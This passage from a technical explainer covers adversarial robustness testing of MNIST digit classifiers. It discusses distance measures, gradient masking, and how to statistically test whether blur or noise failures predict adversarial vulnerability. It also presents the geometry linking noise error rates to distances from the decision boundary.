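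Very large distances are also less meaningful. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any digit into a uniform grey square. They also show changes with L2 lengths of up to 4 that could mislead people. For distances beyond those sizes, it is safer to record only that the attack found nothing smaller.

### Why MNIST can look more robust than it is

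Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues report in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST digit are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. A network can exploit this by first rounding every pixel to 0 or 1. With an L-infinity budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, and rounding undoes both changes. The attacker can affect the rounded image only through the pixels between 0.2 and 0.8, which are about 47 of the 784.

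Rounding helps much less against an L2 attack. A black pixel rounds to white once it is raised to 0.5, so an L2 budget of 1.5 is enough to flip nine black pixels (√(9 × 0.25) = 1.5). Changing every pixel by 0.3 gives a much larger L2 length, 8.4, but has almost no effect on a network that rounds.

Mądry and colleagues found that their network had learned something similar by itself. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and each just scaled the image and cut off values below a threshold. When they built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD still fooled it on every test image. Others had more success with thresholds alone. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), got close to the best known robustness at a budget of 0.1 by adding a thresholding layer, though doing so made no clear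 difference on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding the inputs of an ordinary network made it about as robust as Mądry and colleagues' trained network.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested these classifiers more thoroughly. They ran many attacks and kept the smallest successful change for each image. They also measured a third distance, the number of pixels changed. Their own classifier, ABS ("analysis by synthesis"), learns a separate model of how each digit looks and picks the digit whose model best explains the image. Each cell below gives the median minimum distance, then the accuracy at the stated budget:

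| Classifier | L2 (budget 1.5) | L-infinity (budget 0.3) | Pixels changed (budget 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% | 9 / 19% |
| Same, with rounded pixels | 0.9 / 3% | 0.34 / 64% | 11 / 38% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% | 4 / 0% |
| ABS | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% | 22 / 78% |
| ABS with rounded pixels | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% | 36 / 82% |

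Rounding raised the ordinary network's L-infinity accuracy from 0% to 64% but did not improve its L2 accuracy. The network from Mądry and colleagues has the highest L-infinity accuracy in the table, but changing four pixels is enough to fool it on a typical image, compared with nine for the ordinary network.

The L-infinity column also shows that the ranking depends on the budget. At 0.3, the budget Mądry and colleagues trained their network for, their network scores 88% and the rounded version of ABS scores 77%. Schott and colleagues note that a budget of 0.35 would have strongly favoured ABS, which does have the larger median distance.

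L-infinity is a poor choice as the only distance in a prediction study on MNIST. If some classifiers threshold their inputs and others don't, their L-infinity scores will mostly reflect that difference. L2 is a better main measure, with L-infinity reported next to it.

L-infinity robustness on MNIST has since improved further. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a network that keeps 94.64% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.3. For 93.98% of the test digits, a verification program can prove that no change within the budget causes an error. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between those two figures, whereas an attack alone gives only an upper bound. The best earlier method in their comparison reached 93.95%, and they describe performance on MNIST as already saturated. They tested only L-infinity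 changes, so the results don't show whether the weakness to L2 changes remains.

A high L-infinity score isn't always good. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a simple thresholding model that resists changes of up to about 0.5 per pixel. The model also ignores some changes that turn one digit into another for a human reader, because the two images become identical after rounding. An attack score would count the unchanged label as a success for the model.

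### When the gradient misleads the attack

Rounding also makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. Nudging a pixel from 0.10 to 0.11 changes nothing after rounding, so the attack has no direction to follow, even if a slightly larger change would fool the network. This is an example of gradient masking, in which an uninformative gradient makes an attack fail, so the network looks more robust than it is.

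Extreme confidence can have the same effect in an ordinary network. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in networks trained on images from paper ballots. The networks often gave one class a probability of 1 and the other 0, and limited numerical precision rounded the remaining gradient to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM then leaves the image unchanged. A modified loss function fixed the problem.

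Errors in measuring a classifier's vulnerability can be large. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's output probabilities, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it every time.

On the network from Mądry and colleagues, PGD results had suggested a median L2 distance above 5, and Schott and colleagues got 9.0 with DeepFool. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's final labels and no gradients, found a median of 1.4. A score based on DeepFool alone would have been more than six times too high.

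Researchers have settled on a handful of checks for masking:

- Stronger attacks should do more damage. PGD should beat FGSM, and attacks that use the network's internals should beat those that see only its outputs. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) applies both checks, and *Auto-ART* (2026) automates the second by flagging discrepancies above a threshold of 0.15.
- Accuracy should fall steadily to zero as the budget grows. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, one network's results under a version of PGD did not change steadily with the budget, which was a warning sign.
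- Once an attack is strong enough, extra steps and restarts should barely matter. *MemLoss* (2025) reports only a nominal drop in accuracy from adding either.
- The gradient should match the measured slope of the loss. *DRIFT* (2025) moves each image a tiny distance forwards and backwards in ten random directions and compares the change in loss with what the gradient predicts.
- Random changes shouldn't find errors that the attack missed.

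The metamorphic tests provide the last check on the attack with little extra work. If the classifier misrecognizes a noisy copy at an L2 distance of 3 from its source image, the source's minimum adversarial distance is at most 3, provided the copy still shows the same digit. If the recorded distance is larger, the attack missed a closer adversarial example, and the tester should run a stronger attack on every image. Simply replacing the recorded distance with 3 would build the association between the two tests into the data.

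Networks that round their inputs require changes to the attack. Schott and colleagues computed gradients as if the rounding step weren't there, and also ran attacks that need no gradients. An ordinary digit classifier probably won't need the gradient workaround, but adding a gradient-free attack such as the Boundary Attack takes little compute on a network this small.

Masking is especially dangerous in a prediction study because it may not affect all images equally. Suppose an attack stalls on the images that the network classifies most confidently. The measured distances for those images will be too large, and the images are also likely to keep their labels under blur and noise because their margins are large. Misrecognitions would then appear to predict vulnerability even if they were unrelated to the true distances.

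## How to test whether one kind of error predicts the other

Running both tests shows, for each source image and classifier, which follow-up images the classifier misrecognised and how large a change the attack needed to fool it. Measuring the association between these two results takes a few lines of code, but interpreting it correctly is much harder.

### Images, classes or classifiers

The tester first has to decide what counts as one observation. For the claim about single images, each observation is a source image, and the classifier stays the same throughout. For the claim about classifiers, each observation is a classifier, so extra test images make its two scores more precise but don't add observations.

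Classes are a third option, but with only ten digits, they work better as a check on the image-level result. Suppose 1s often fail when shifted and are also easy to attack. Shift failures and vulnerability to attack will then be associated across the whole test set, even if shift failures don't predict which 1s are easier to attack. Repeating the analysis separately for each digit would reveal this.

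For the claim about retraining, each observation is a pair of networks that differ only in whether they had the extra training. Both should classify the same images. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains why, using tests of language models. If two models tend to do badly on the same questions, comparing them question by question gives a smaller standard error than comparing their average scores. By Miller's formula, if the two models' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be for uncorrelated scores.

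### Three measures of association

The right statistic depends on whether each result is a yes or no, or a matter of degree:

| Metamorphic result | Attack result | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Failed or passed | Fooled or not at a fixed budget | Risk ratio |
| Share of follow-up images misrecognised | Fooled or not at a fixed budget | Area under the ROC curve |
| Share of follow-up images misrecognised | Minimum adversarial distance | Rank correlation |

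The risk ratio compares how often the attack succeeds on the two groups of images:

$$RR=\frac{P(\text{attack succeeds}\mid\text{failed metamorphic test})}{P(\text{attack succeeds}\mid\text{passed metamorphic test})}$$

A ratio of 1 means no association.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen attackable image has a higher failure score than a randomly chosen image that resists the attack, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The failure score could be the one Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020) used in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*. They made about 50 randomly rotated and shifted copies of each image and recorded the share that the network classified correctly.

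A rank correlation measures whether two lists of numbers put things in the same order. Kendall's τ uses every possible pair:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose four classifiers have misrecognition rates of 5%, 8%, 12% and 20%, and median adversarial distances of 1.6, 1.7, 1.2 and 0.9. In five of the six pairs, the classifier with more misrecognitions has the shorter distance, so Kendall's τ = (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67. The sign is negative because a shorter distance means a more vulnerable classifier. Spearman's ρ, the other common choice, is the ordinary correlation calculated on ranks. Both suit comparisons between classifiers, where the two scores are nearly always graded.

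### An invented example with 1,000 digits

The following numbers are invented. A classifier labels 1,000 source digits correctly, and 200 of them fail a metamorphic test. An attack at a fixed budget then gives these results:

| | Attack succeeds | Attack fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed metamorphic test | 120 (60%) | 80 | 200 |
| Passed metamorphic test | 240 (30%) | 560 | 800 |
| Total | 360 (36%) | 640 | 1,000 |

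The risk ratio is 60/30 = 2, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 to 2.3, so chance is a poor explanation. But a tester who relied on the failures would find only 120 of the 360 attackable digits, and the AUC is just 0.60.

The same problem arises in genetics, where *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* (Jakobsdottir, Gorin and colleagues, 2009) shows that gene variants strongly linked to a disease can be poor at predicting who will get it. The paper measures the strength of the link with the odds ratio, which is (120/80)/(240/560) = 3.5 in the digit example. Even with an odds ratio of 10, a yes-or-no marker that caught 80% of cases would wrongly flag 29% of healthy people.

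They also show that the share of flagged people who have a disease depends heavily on how common it is. Their model for an eye disease has an AUC of 0.79. If 15% of people have the disease, 30% of those the model flags as high-risk have it, but if only 1.5% of people have it, the figure is 3%. In an attack study, the budget determines how common attackable images are, so a smaller budget would tend to lower the 60% in the example even if the AUC stayed the same. A larger budget would lower the maximum possible risk ratio. If the attack fooled 80% of the digits that passed, the ratio could not exceed 1.25.

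Now split the same 1,000 digits by the classifier's margin on the source image:

| | Attackable among those that failed | Attackable among those that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Low margin (320 digits) | 112 of 160 (70%) | 112 of 160 (70%) |
| High margin (680 digits) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 128 of 640 (20%) |
| All 1,000 digits | 120 of 200 (60%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |

The association disappears within each group. The overall ratio is 2 only because 80% of the failing digits have low margins, compared with 20% of the passing ones. Margin is a confounder, a third factor that is linked to both results and creates an association between them.

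The failures predict vulnerability, but they don't improve the prediction for a tester who knows the margin. Flagging every low-margin digit would catch 224 of the 360 attackable digits, and 70% of the flagged digits would be attackable. Both figures are higher than the metamorphic test's, and margin has an AUC of 0.74. The metamorphic test would still help someone who can see the classifier's labels but not its scores.

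Two margin groups are enough for an invented example but too coarse for real data. Within the low-margin group, the digits with the lowest margins could be both the most likely to fail the metamorphic test and the easiest to attack. The two kinds of error would then be associated within that group, even if margin fully explained the association. Using many narrow margin bands, or a regression that includes margin as a continuous variable, is safer.

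### How much margin explains in practice

Margin can predict very well which images are vulnerable to attack. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) compared margin with the minimum adversarial distance for 32 adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For 30 of them, margin alone separated vulnerable images from resistant ones with an AUC between 0.93 and 0.98. The other two scored 0.67 and 0.83, so the relationship isn't guaranteed, and an ordinary digit classifier might behave differently.

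Margin also appears to matter for degradations. Zhong and colleagues found that the images most fragile under rotation and shifting tend to lie near the boundaries between classes in the network's internal features. But low confidence identified only some of these images. For roughly 6,500 images, one Fashion-MNIST network misclassified more than a quarter of each image's variants. Flagging images below a preset confidence level found 428 of them, with 11 false alarms. A higher cutoff would have found more, so these numbers understate how well confidence can predict fragility. Still, Zhong and colleagues report that the network classified many fragile images correctly and with high confidence.

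Metamorphic failures could therefore contain information that the margin doesn't. Whether that information helps predict attacks is exactly what the split by margin tests.

### Counting independent observations

Follow-up images made from the same digit image tend to fail together, and they share one minimum adversarial distance, so a standard error that treats them as independent will be too small.

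Clustered standard errors correct for this. In slightly simplified form, Miller's formula for the standard error of a failure rate is:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

In this formula, n is the total number of follow-up images, c is a source image, s is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and s̄ is the overall failure rate. The formula adds up the deviations for each source image before squaring them. The deviations mostly cancel if the variants are independent, but they accumulate and increase the standard error if the variants fail together. Miller found a clustered standard error three times the naive one on a reading test with several questions about each passage.

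The problem could be worse for digits, since variants of one picture are more alike than questions about one passage. In *Beyond Point Estimates*, Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) simulated data with 50 to 200 clusters of 100 to 300 observations each. When observations within a cluster were strongly correlated, naive 95% confidence intervals often contained the true value only 20% to 40% of the time. Clustered intervals came close to 95%, though they were slightly less reliable with 50 clusters than with 200. Wildandyawan and Nishi had ten source images, which is too few to trust this correction. For small samples, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods over the standard formulas, including a version for clustered data, but no formula can make up for having only ten source images.

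The simplest solution is to give each source image one row that records the share of its follow-up images that failed. Adding follow-up images then makes that share more precise without inflating the sample size.

Studies usually have fewer classifiers than images. Three classifiers can be ranked in six orders, so two unrelated tests will rank them identically one time in six. No result from three classifiers can reach the usual 5% significance level. The chance of a perfect match falls to 1 in 24 with four classifiers and 1 in 120 with five. Real correlations are rarely perfect, and Spearman's ρ has to be about 0.65 to be significant with ten classifiers and about 0.45 with 20.

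A permutation test calculates such probabilities directly. It shuffles one of the two lists many times and counts how often the correlation is at least as strong as in the real data. *STAMP* (2026) used 5,000 shuffles to test whether a stability score predicted the accuracy of 27 networks on degraded photographs. The correlations for the 15 individual degradations ranged from 0.76 to 0.93, so no single degradation was responsible for the overall correlation of 0.905.

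Shuffling assumes that the classifiers are independent, which they often aren't. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) calculated Kendall's τ for 100 networks to test whether robustness to attack is correlated with test coverage, which measures how much of a network's internal activity a test set triggers. They found little correlation. But 75 of the networks were retrained copies of the other 25, and the 56 MNIST networks came from only 14 originals. The results also varied between families of networks, and one family often showed correlations in the opposite direction from the others, which a single correlation across all families can hide.

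Training the same architecture several times is still worthwhile. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The standard deviation of their accuracies was only 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao then used a verification program to try to prove, for each image, that no change of up to 0.007 per pixel would alter the label. The program succeeded for an average of 54% of images, but the standard deviation across networks was 29 percentage points.

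Some of that spread may come from how hard each network is to verify. The ordinary MNIST network that Schott and colleagues attacked had a median L-infinity distance of 0.08, more than ten times this budget, so probably many of the missing proofs don't correspond to real adversarial examples. Even so, a tester who trains one network per architecture can't tell whether a difference comes from the architecture or the seed.

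### Accuracy, floors and ceilings

The two scores may be correlated only because some classifiers in the study are better trained than others. A badly trained classifier will probably have more misrecognitions and also be easier to attack.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, dealt with this problem in a comparison of 204 networks trained on ImageNet photographs. They give the example of one classifier whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on a harder test set, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher score on the harder set but loses far more accuracy. Their solution is to subtract the accuracy that one would expect from the ordinary test:

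$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here acc₁ is a classifier's accuracy on the ordinary test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the harder one, and β is a trend line fitted to standard networks. The result, ρ, is called effective robustness and is unrelated to Spearman's ρ. The line is fitted on a logit scale, log(acc/(1 − acc)), which stretches differences near 100%. That would suit MNIST, where going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors.

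In a prediction study, the tester can make this adjustment to both the metamorphic score and the attack score, then correlate what remains. The tester can also train all the networks to the same accuracy, as Le and Cao did by stopping at 99.4%. They used the test set to decide when to stop, but a separate validation set would be cleaner. Counting only source images that a classifier labels correctly also helps, but it isn't enough, because a better-trained classifier may also have larger margins on those images.

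Scores can also bunch up at the bottom or top of the scale. Taori and colleagues tested their networks on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that one network had misclassified. Every network less accurate than that one scored close to chance, so the test couldn't rank them. Attacks on ordinary MNIST networks at a budget of 0.3 have the same problem. Ngnawé and colleagues note that distances may not be meaningful for networks where every image is vulnerable.

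Mild degradations cause the opposite problem. Mu and Gilmer's ordinary network misclassified under 2% of digits with shot noise, including some it also got wrong without the noise. In either case, a weak correlation may only mean that one of the scores barely varied. Using minimum distances and testing several strengths of each degradation avoids most of this problem.

### Choosing the degradations too late

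A tester who looks at the attack results before choosing among 15 degradations will probably find one that seems to predict them. If none of the 15 had any real association with vulnerability and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 54%. Trying three attack budgets as well gives 45 correlations, of which about two would be significant by chance.

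The choice of benchmark and perturbation budget can make a big difference to the result. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared networks' scores on many benchmarks with their robust accuracy at three perturbation budgets. The correlations varied widely between benchmarks, and some changed significantly as the budget grew.

Testers often guard against coincidental patterns by confirming the result on new images. This works for claims about images, but a claim about classifiers needs to be tested on new classifiers. When Le and Cao split their 100 MNIST images into two halves, the ten networks' scores on one half had a correlation of at least 0.97 with their scores on the other. A coincidental pattern among the ten networks would therefore probably reappear on new images of the same kind.

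### A minimal study

A study that avoids these problems is well within reach for MNIST, where networks are small and quick to train:

1. Train at least five networks with different seeds for each of five or more architectures, stopping at the same validation accuracy. Keep all of them, including the unusually weak or robust ones.
2. Take source images that no network has trained on and divide them at random into a pilot set and a final set. Splitting MNIST's test set down the middle would put the easier digits in one half.
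3. Use the pilot set and a few spare networks to choose the degradations, their strengths, the attack and the budget. Write these down before touching the final set.
4. Run both tests on the final set. For each network and source image, record the margin, the share of follow-up images misrecognised and the minimum adversarial distance.
5. For images, predict which ones are attackable from the margin alone, then from the margin and the failures together. Fit both models on the pilot set and compare their AUCs on the final set.
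6. For classifiers, calculate the rank correlation after adjusting for clean accuracy, both within each architecture and between architectures.

The margin baseline in step 5 takes almost no extra computation, because the classifier already computes the scores. A similar measure has done well at a related task, finding the images that a network misclassifies. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, a 2022 replication study, compared methods for this task, including a score based only on the network's class probabilities. That score took less than two seconds to rank an MNIST test set and found errors sooner than the coverage measures did, on both ordinary and degraded images.

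The last thing to settle in advance is what would count as success. Hong and colleagues treat this as a formal test, in which the data have to show that the true value exceeds a threshold θ₀. If the tester expects a true value of θ₁, the number of independent observations needed is about:

$$N\approx V\left(\frac{z_\alpha+z_\beta}{\theta_1-\theta_0}\right)^2$$

V is the variance of one observation, and the two z values depend on the accepted risks of a false positive (α) and a false negative (β). For risks of 5% and 20%, the z values are 1.645 and 0.842. Suppose the tester decides that failures are useful if more than 50% of failing digits are attackable, and expects the true figure to be 60%. Then V = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and N is about 149 failing digits. If a fifth of the digits fail, the tester needs about 745 source images per classifier.

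The invented classifier would pass this test. It has 200 failing digits, and the one-sided 95% lower bound on its 60% is about 54%. But the tester should also set a threshold for improvement over the baseline, such as requiring that adding the failures raise the AUC by at least 0.02. The invented classifier would not meet this threshold, because its AUC is 0.74 with or without the failures.

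## Why errors under random noise can reveal nearby adversarial examples

A correlation between the two kinds of error is easier to trust if there is a reason to expect it. For one degradation, random noise, simple geometry gives a reason. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) use this geometry to argue that adversarial examples are about as close to the original images as we should expect, given how often the same classifiers misclassify noisy images.

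### From an error rate to a distance

We can treat an image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, so 784 dimensions for an MNIST digit. The decision boundary is the surface in this space where the classifier's label changes. Suppose the boundary near a correctly classified digit is flat and lies at an L2 distance d from it. A tester then adds Gaussian noise by adding an independent, normally distributed random number with standard deviation s to every pixel.

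Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can change the label, because moving parallel to a flat boundary never brings the image closer to it. However many pixels there are, that part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation s. The label changes when this number exceeds d, so the error rate m and the distance d determine each other:

$$m=\Phi\left(-\frac{d}{s}\right),\qquad d=-s\,\Phi^{-1}(m)$$

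Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number (mean 0, standard deviation 1) is below t. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back to t. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −2.33, because about 1% of standard normal numbers are below −2.33.

If the classifier misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at s = 0.1, the boundary is at a distance of 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 from the original image. The noise has a length of about 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, so the nearest error is twelve times closer to the original than the noisy copies are. Almost all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary and has no effect. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% moves the boundary only from 0.23 to 0.37.

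The formula applies to one image at a time. Ford and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network misclassified 3.1% of the test digits at s = 0.3, up from 0.8% without noise. Putting 3.1% into the formula wouldn't give the distance for a typical digit, because a few fragile digits could account for most of the errors.

Typical digits may show no errors. The ordinary network that Schott and colleagues attacked had a median L2 distance of 1.1. With a flat boundary at that distance, noise with s = 0.3 would cause an error in about one of every 8,000 copies. A tester who makes 100 copies will probably see no failures, and can conclude only that m is probably below 3% and d above 0.56. To get a 1% failure rate on this digit, the tester would need s = 0.47, which is very strong noise on a 0-to-1 scale.

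Clipping makes the formula inexact even for a flat boundary. Testers usually force noisy pixels back into the 0-to-1 range, and most MNIST pixels start at one end of it. Clipping therefore cancels about half of the changes to those pixels. The remaining changes all brighten the background or darken the ink, so the noise also reduces contrast.

### How well the formula fits real networks

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Some had ordinary training, some had trained on noisy images, and one CIFAR-10 network had adversarial training. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. The formula predicts that the distance to the nearest error is 2.33 times the noise level, and most results were close to that prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated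 the most, with errors farther away than predicted.

This is good evidence that the formula works for groups of images, but weaker evidence that it works for single images, because each plotted point shows the medians for 50 images. PGD can also miss the nearest error, and it was run only up to a distance of 1.

Their individual examples are more mixed. For one CIFAR-10 image, noise with s = 0.05 caused errors 1.7% of the time, which implies a distance of 0.11, and PGD found an error at 0.12. For another, 0.21% of copies with s = 0.04 came out as "frog", and PGD found an error at 0.159. (They give the predicted distance as 0.081, but the formula gives 0.115 for that error rate.)

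A more serious problem is that a classifier with many classes has many boundaries, and the error rate for one wrong label is a poor guide to the distance to another label's boundary. For an ImageNet picture of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle at s = 0.08. The formula puts the poodle boundary at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label succeeded at 0.189. But an attack free to use any wrong label made the network classify the panda as an indri, a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024.

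Misclassified noisy copies of an image can be used to construct an adversarial example. For the image with the 1.7% error rate, Ford and colleagues averaged many of the noisy copies that the network got wrong. Averaging mostly cancelled the parts of the noise parallel to the boundary but kept the parts pointing across it. The network still misclassified the averaged image, which was only 0.33 from the original, compared with about 2.8 for a single noisy copy.

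None of these measurements are from MNIST. The only MNIST result that bears on the formula comes from Ford and colleagues, who report that the flat-boundary assumption fails for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which thresholds its inputs.

### A bound that needs no flat boundary

Real boundaries curve, so Ford and colleagues also used a theorem that holds for errors of any shape, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If noise with standard deviation s fools the classifier on a share m of an image's noisy copies, and m is below one half, then

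$$\text{median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error}\ \le\ -s\,\Phi^{-1}(m)$$

The two sides are equal when the boundary is flat. No other boundary with the same error rate can keep errors farther from the typical noisy copy. With s = 0.1 and m = 1%, at least half of the noisy copies must be within 0.23 of an error.

However, the theorem limits the distance to the nearest error from noisy copies, not from the clean image. A classifier could be right about everything within 2.96 of a clean digit and wrong about everything beyond. Noise with s = 0.1 has a length close to 2.8 and exceeds 2.96 about 1% of the time, so the error rate is about 1%. The typical noisy copy is about 0.16 from an error, which is within the theorem's limit. Yet the clean digit's minimum adversarial distance is 2.96, nearly 13 times what the flat-boundary formula would give.

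The formula can also be wrong in the other direction. If the errors fill a thin spike that almost touches the clean digit, noise will rarely land in it, but an attack could easily find it.

Ford and colleagues made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and ran PGD on every copy to find a nearby error. For all five networks, the median distances to these errors were already close to the maximum the theorem allows, so making noisy images much harder to attack would require far fewer errors under noise. For digits with s = 0.3, keeping the typical noisy copy at least 1.5 from an error would require an error rate below about 1 in 3.5 million. This limit matters if a classifier's inputs are already noisy when an attacker gets to them, although noise from a real scanner won't be exactly Gaussian.

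### Why blur is different from noise

Even with a perfectly flat boundary, the link depends on what kind of change the tester makes and how the attacker measures distance.

Suppose a linear classifier for two digits has 784 weights, all of size w but with mixed signs. An attacker who changes every pixel by a in the harmful direction lowers the margin by 784aw. Random noise with a standard deviation of a per pixel changes the margin by only about √784 × aw = 28aw, because most of the effects cancel. The attack is therefore 28 times as effective as noise of the same per-pixel size. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 causes errors on an image 1% of the time, the attacker needs to change each pixel by only 0.1 × 2.33/28 = 0.0083, or about two of the 255 grey levels.

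Suppose another linear classifier uses only one pixel, with the same margin and a weight of 28w. Noise affects its margin as much as before, so it has the same error rate and the same L2 distance of 0.23. But an attacker has to change that one pixel by the full 0.23, which makes its L-infinity distance 28 times that of the first classifier. Noise errors are therefore a better guide to L2 robustness than to L-infinity robustness, which is one more reason to make L2 the main measure in a study of digits.

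Blur and rotation are less informative still. Noise has a component in every direction, while blurring a particular digit by a particular amount moves it in just one. Here are three invented linear classifiers, each with a margin of 1 on the same digit. Blurring moves the digit a distance of 3 in one direction, and the weights show how fast the margin falls along that direction and along another one at right angles to it:

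| Classifier | Weight along the blur direction | Weight along the other direction | Margin after blur | L2 distance to the boundary | Error rate under noise (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 2.0 | Practically 0% |
| B | 0.5 | 5 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 2.3% |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.3% |

A and B fail the blur test by the same amount, though B is ten times easier to attack. C passes the test but is as easy to attack as B. Because A and B fail the blur test, each must have an error within a distance of 2, but the nearest error could be closer, and the test can't measure by how much. The noise test correctly separates A from the other two.

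All three classifiers also have the same margin on the original digit, so margin wouldn't distinguish them either. If blur failures predict vulnerability to attacks on real classifiers, the reason must be something that doesn't follow from the geometry, such as the same digits being close to the boundary in many directions at once.

Some searches fall between random noise and a full attack because they cover only a few directions. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) analyses this "semi-random" case and derives bounds that depend on the number of directions and the curvature of the boundary. On MNIST, where images have 784 pixels, the smallest successful change within k randomly chosen directions is roughly √(784/k) times the true minimum distance if the boundary is flat. The factor is about 28 for one direction, 7 for 16 directions, and 1 for all 784. A tester who searches over blur,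 rotation and shear also explores only a few directions, but they aren't random, so the search could do much better or much worse than these factors suggest.

### Classifiers that look stable under noise

Other researchers have used similar geometry to argue that noise is a poor way to find adversarial weaknesses. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, show that a classifier can be accurate, almost unaffected by large random changes, and still easy to attack on nearly every image. They start with an image at a distance d from a flat boundary and pick random changes evenly from a ball of radius r around it. With n pixels,

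$$P(\text{wrong label})\ \le\ \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{d^2}{r^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

For an MNIST-sized image, the limit is about 1% when r is ten times d, and about 6 in 100 million when r is five times d.

They then extend this to whole datasets. In their basic model, each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1, the balls' centres are a distance 2a apart, and the boundary is a flat surface halfway between them. The data needn't be spread evenly, but no region can be too densely packed. With evenly spread data, a = 0.2 and 784 dimensions, their formulas give:

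- an accuracy above 99.9999%;
- an adversarial change of length 0.4 or less for more than 99.9999% of images;
- an error rate below 0.04% for random changes drawn from a ball of radius 0.4.

With ten dimensions, the same formulas guarantee an accuracy of only 59%. The effect comes from having many pixels, because most points in a high-dimensional ball are close to any flat surface through its centre. A more general version allows curved boundaries, as long as they don't slope too steeply away from a plane.

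The result also depends on a gap between the typical image and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues call this gap a margin, meaning a distance between images rather than a difference in scores. When they removed the gap by using two half-balls that touch along their flat faces, random changes kept causing errors no matter how many dimensions there were.

These results don't conflict with the formula from Ford and colleagues. They differ in what stays fixed as images get larger. Ford and colleagues fix the noise per pixel, so its total length grows with the number of pixels. Sutton and colleagues fix the total length, so the noise per pixel shrinks. For a flat boundary at a distance of 0.23, the formula gives:

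| Values per image | Error rate with s fixed at 0.1 | Error rate with total length fixed at 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 20% |
| 784 (MNIST) | 1% | 1% |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 1% | 0.0002% |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 1% | Practically 0% |

How useful the noise is to a tester depends on its strength relative to the distance to the boundary. On an ordinary MNIST network, a digit at the median distance of 1.1 would almost never be misclassified under noise with s = 0.1, so it would look safe. At s = 0.5, ignoring clipping, the error rate would be about 1.4%, which is high enough to estimate the distance from a few thousand noisy copies.

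### Random changes up to ten times as long as the attack

Sutton and colleagues also tested real networks. For the three smaller datasets, they trained a separate network to distinguish each pair of classes they used. They attacked each correctly classified image by moving it along the gradient of the loss, trying 256 lengths up to 5. If the attack worked, they tried 2,000 random changes, scaled to a multiple of the successful attack's length. These are the results on test images, with medians across the pairs of classes for the first three rows:

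| Dataset | Images the attack fooled | Fooled by any of 2,000 random changes, 2× length | 5× length | 10× length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet (ResNet50) | 94.2% | Virtually 0% | Virtually 0% | 2.5% |

The last three columns include only images on which the attack had fooled the classifier. They count an image as a success if even one of 2,000 random changes fooled the classifier, so the error rate per change is much lower.

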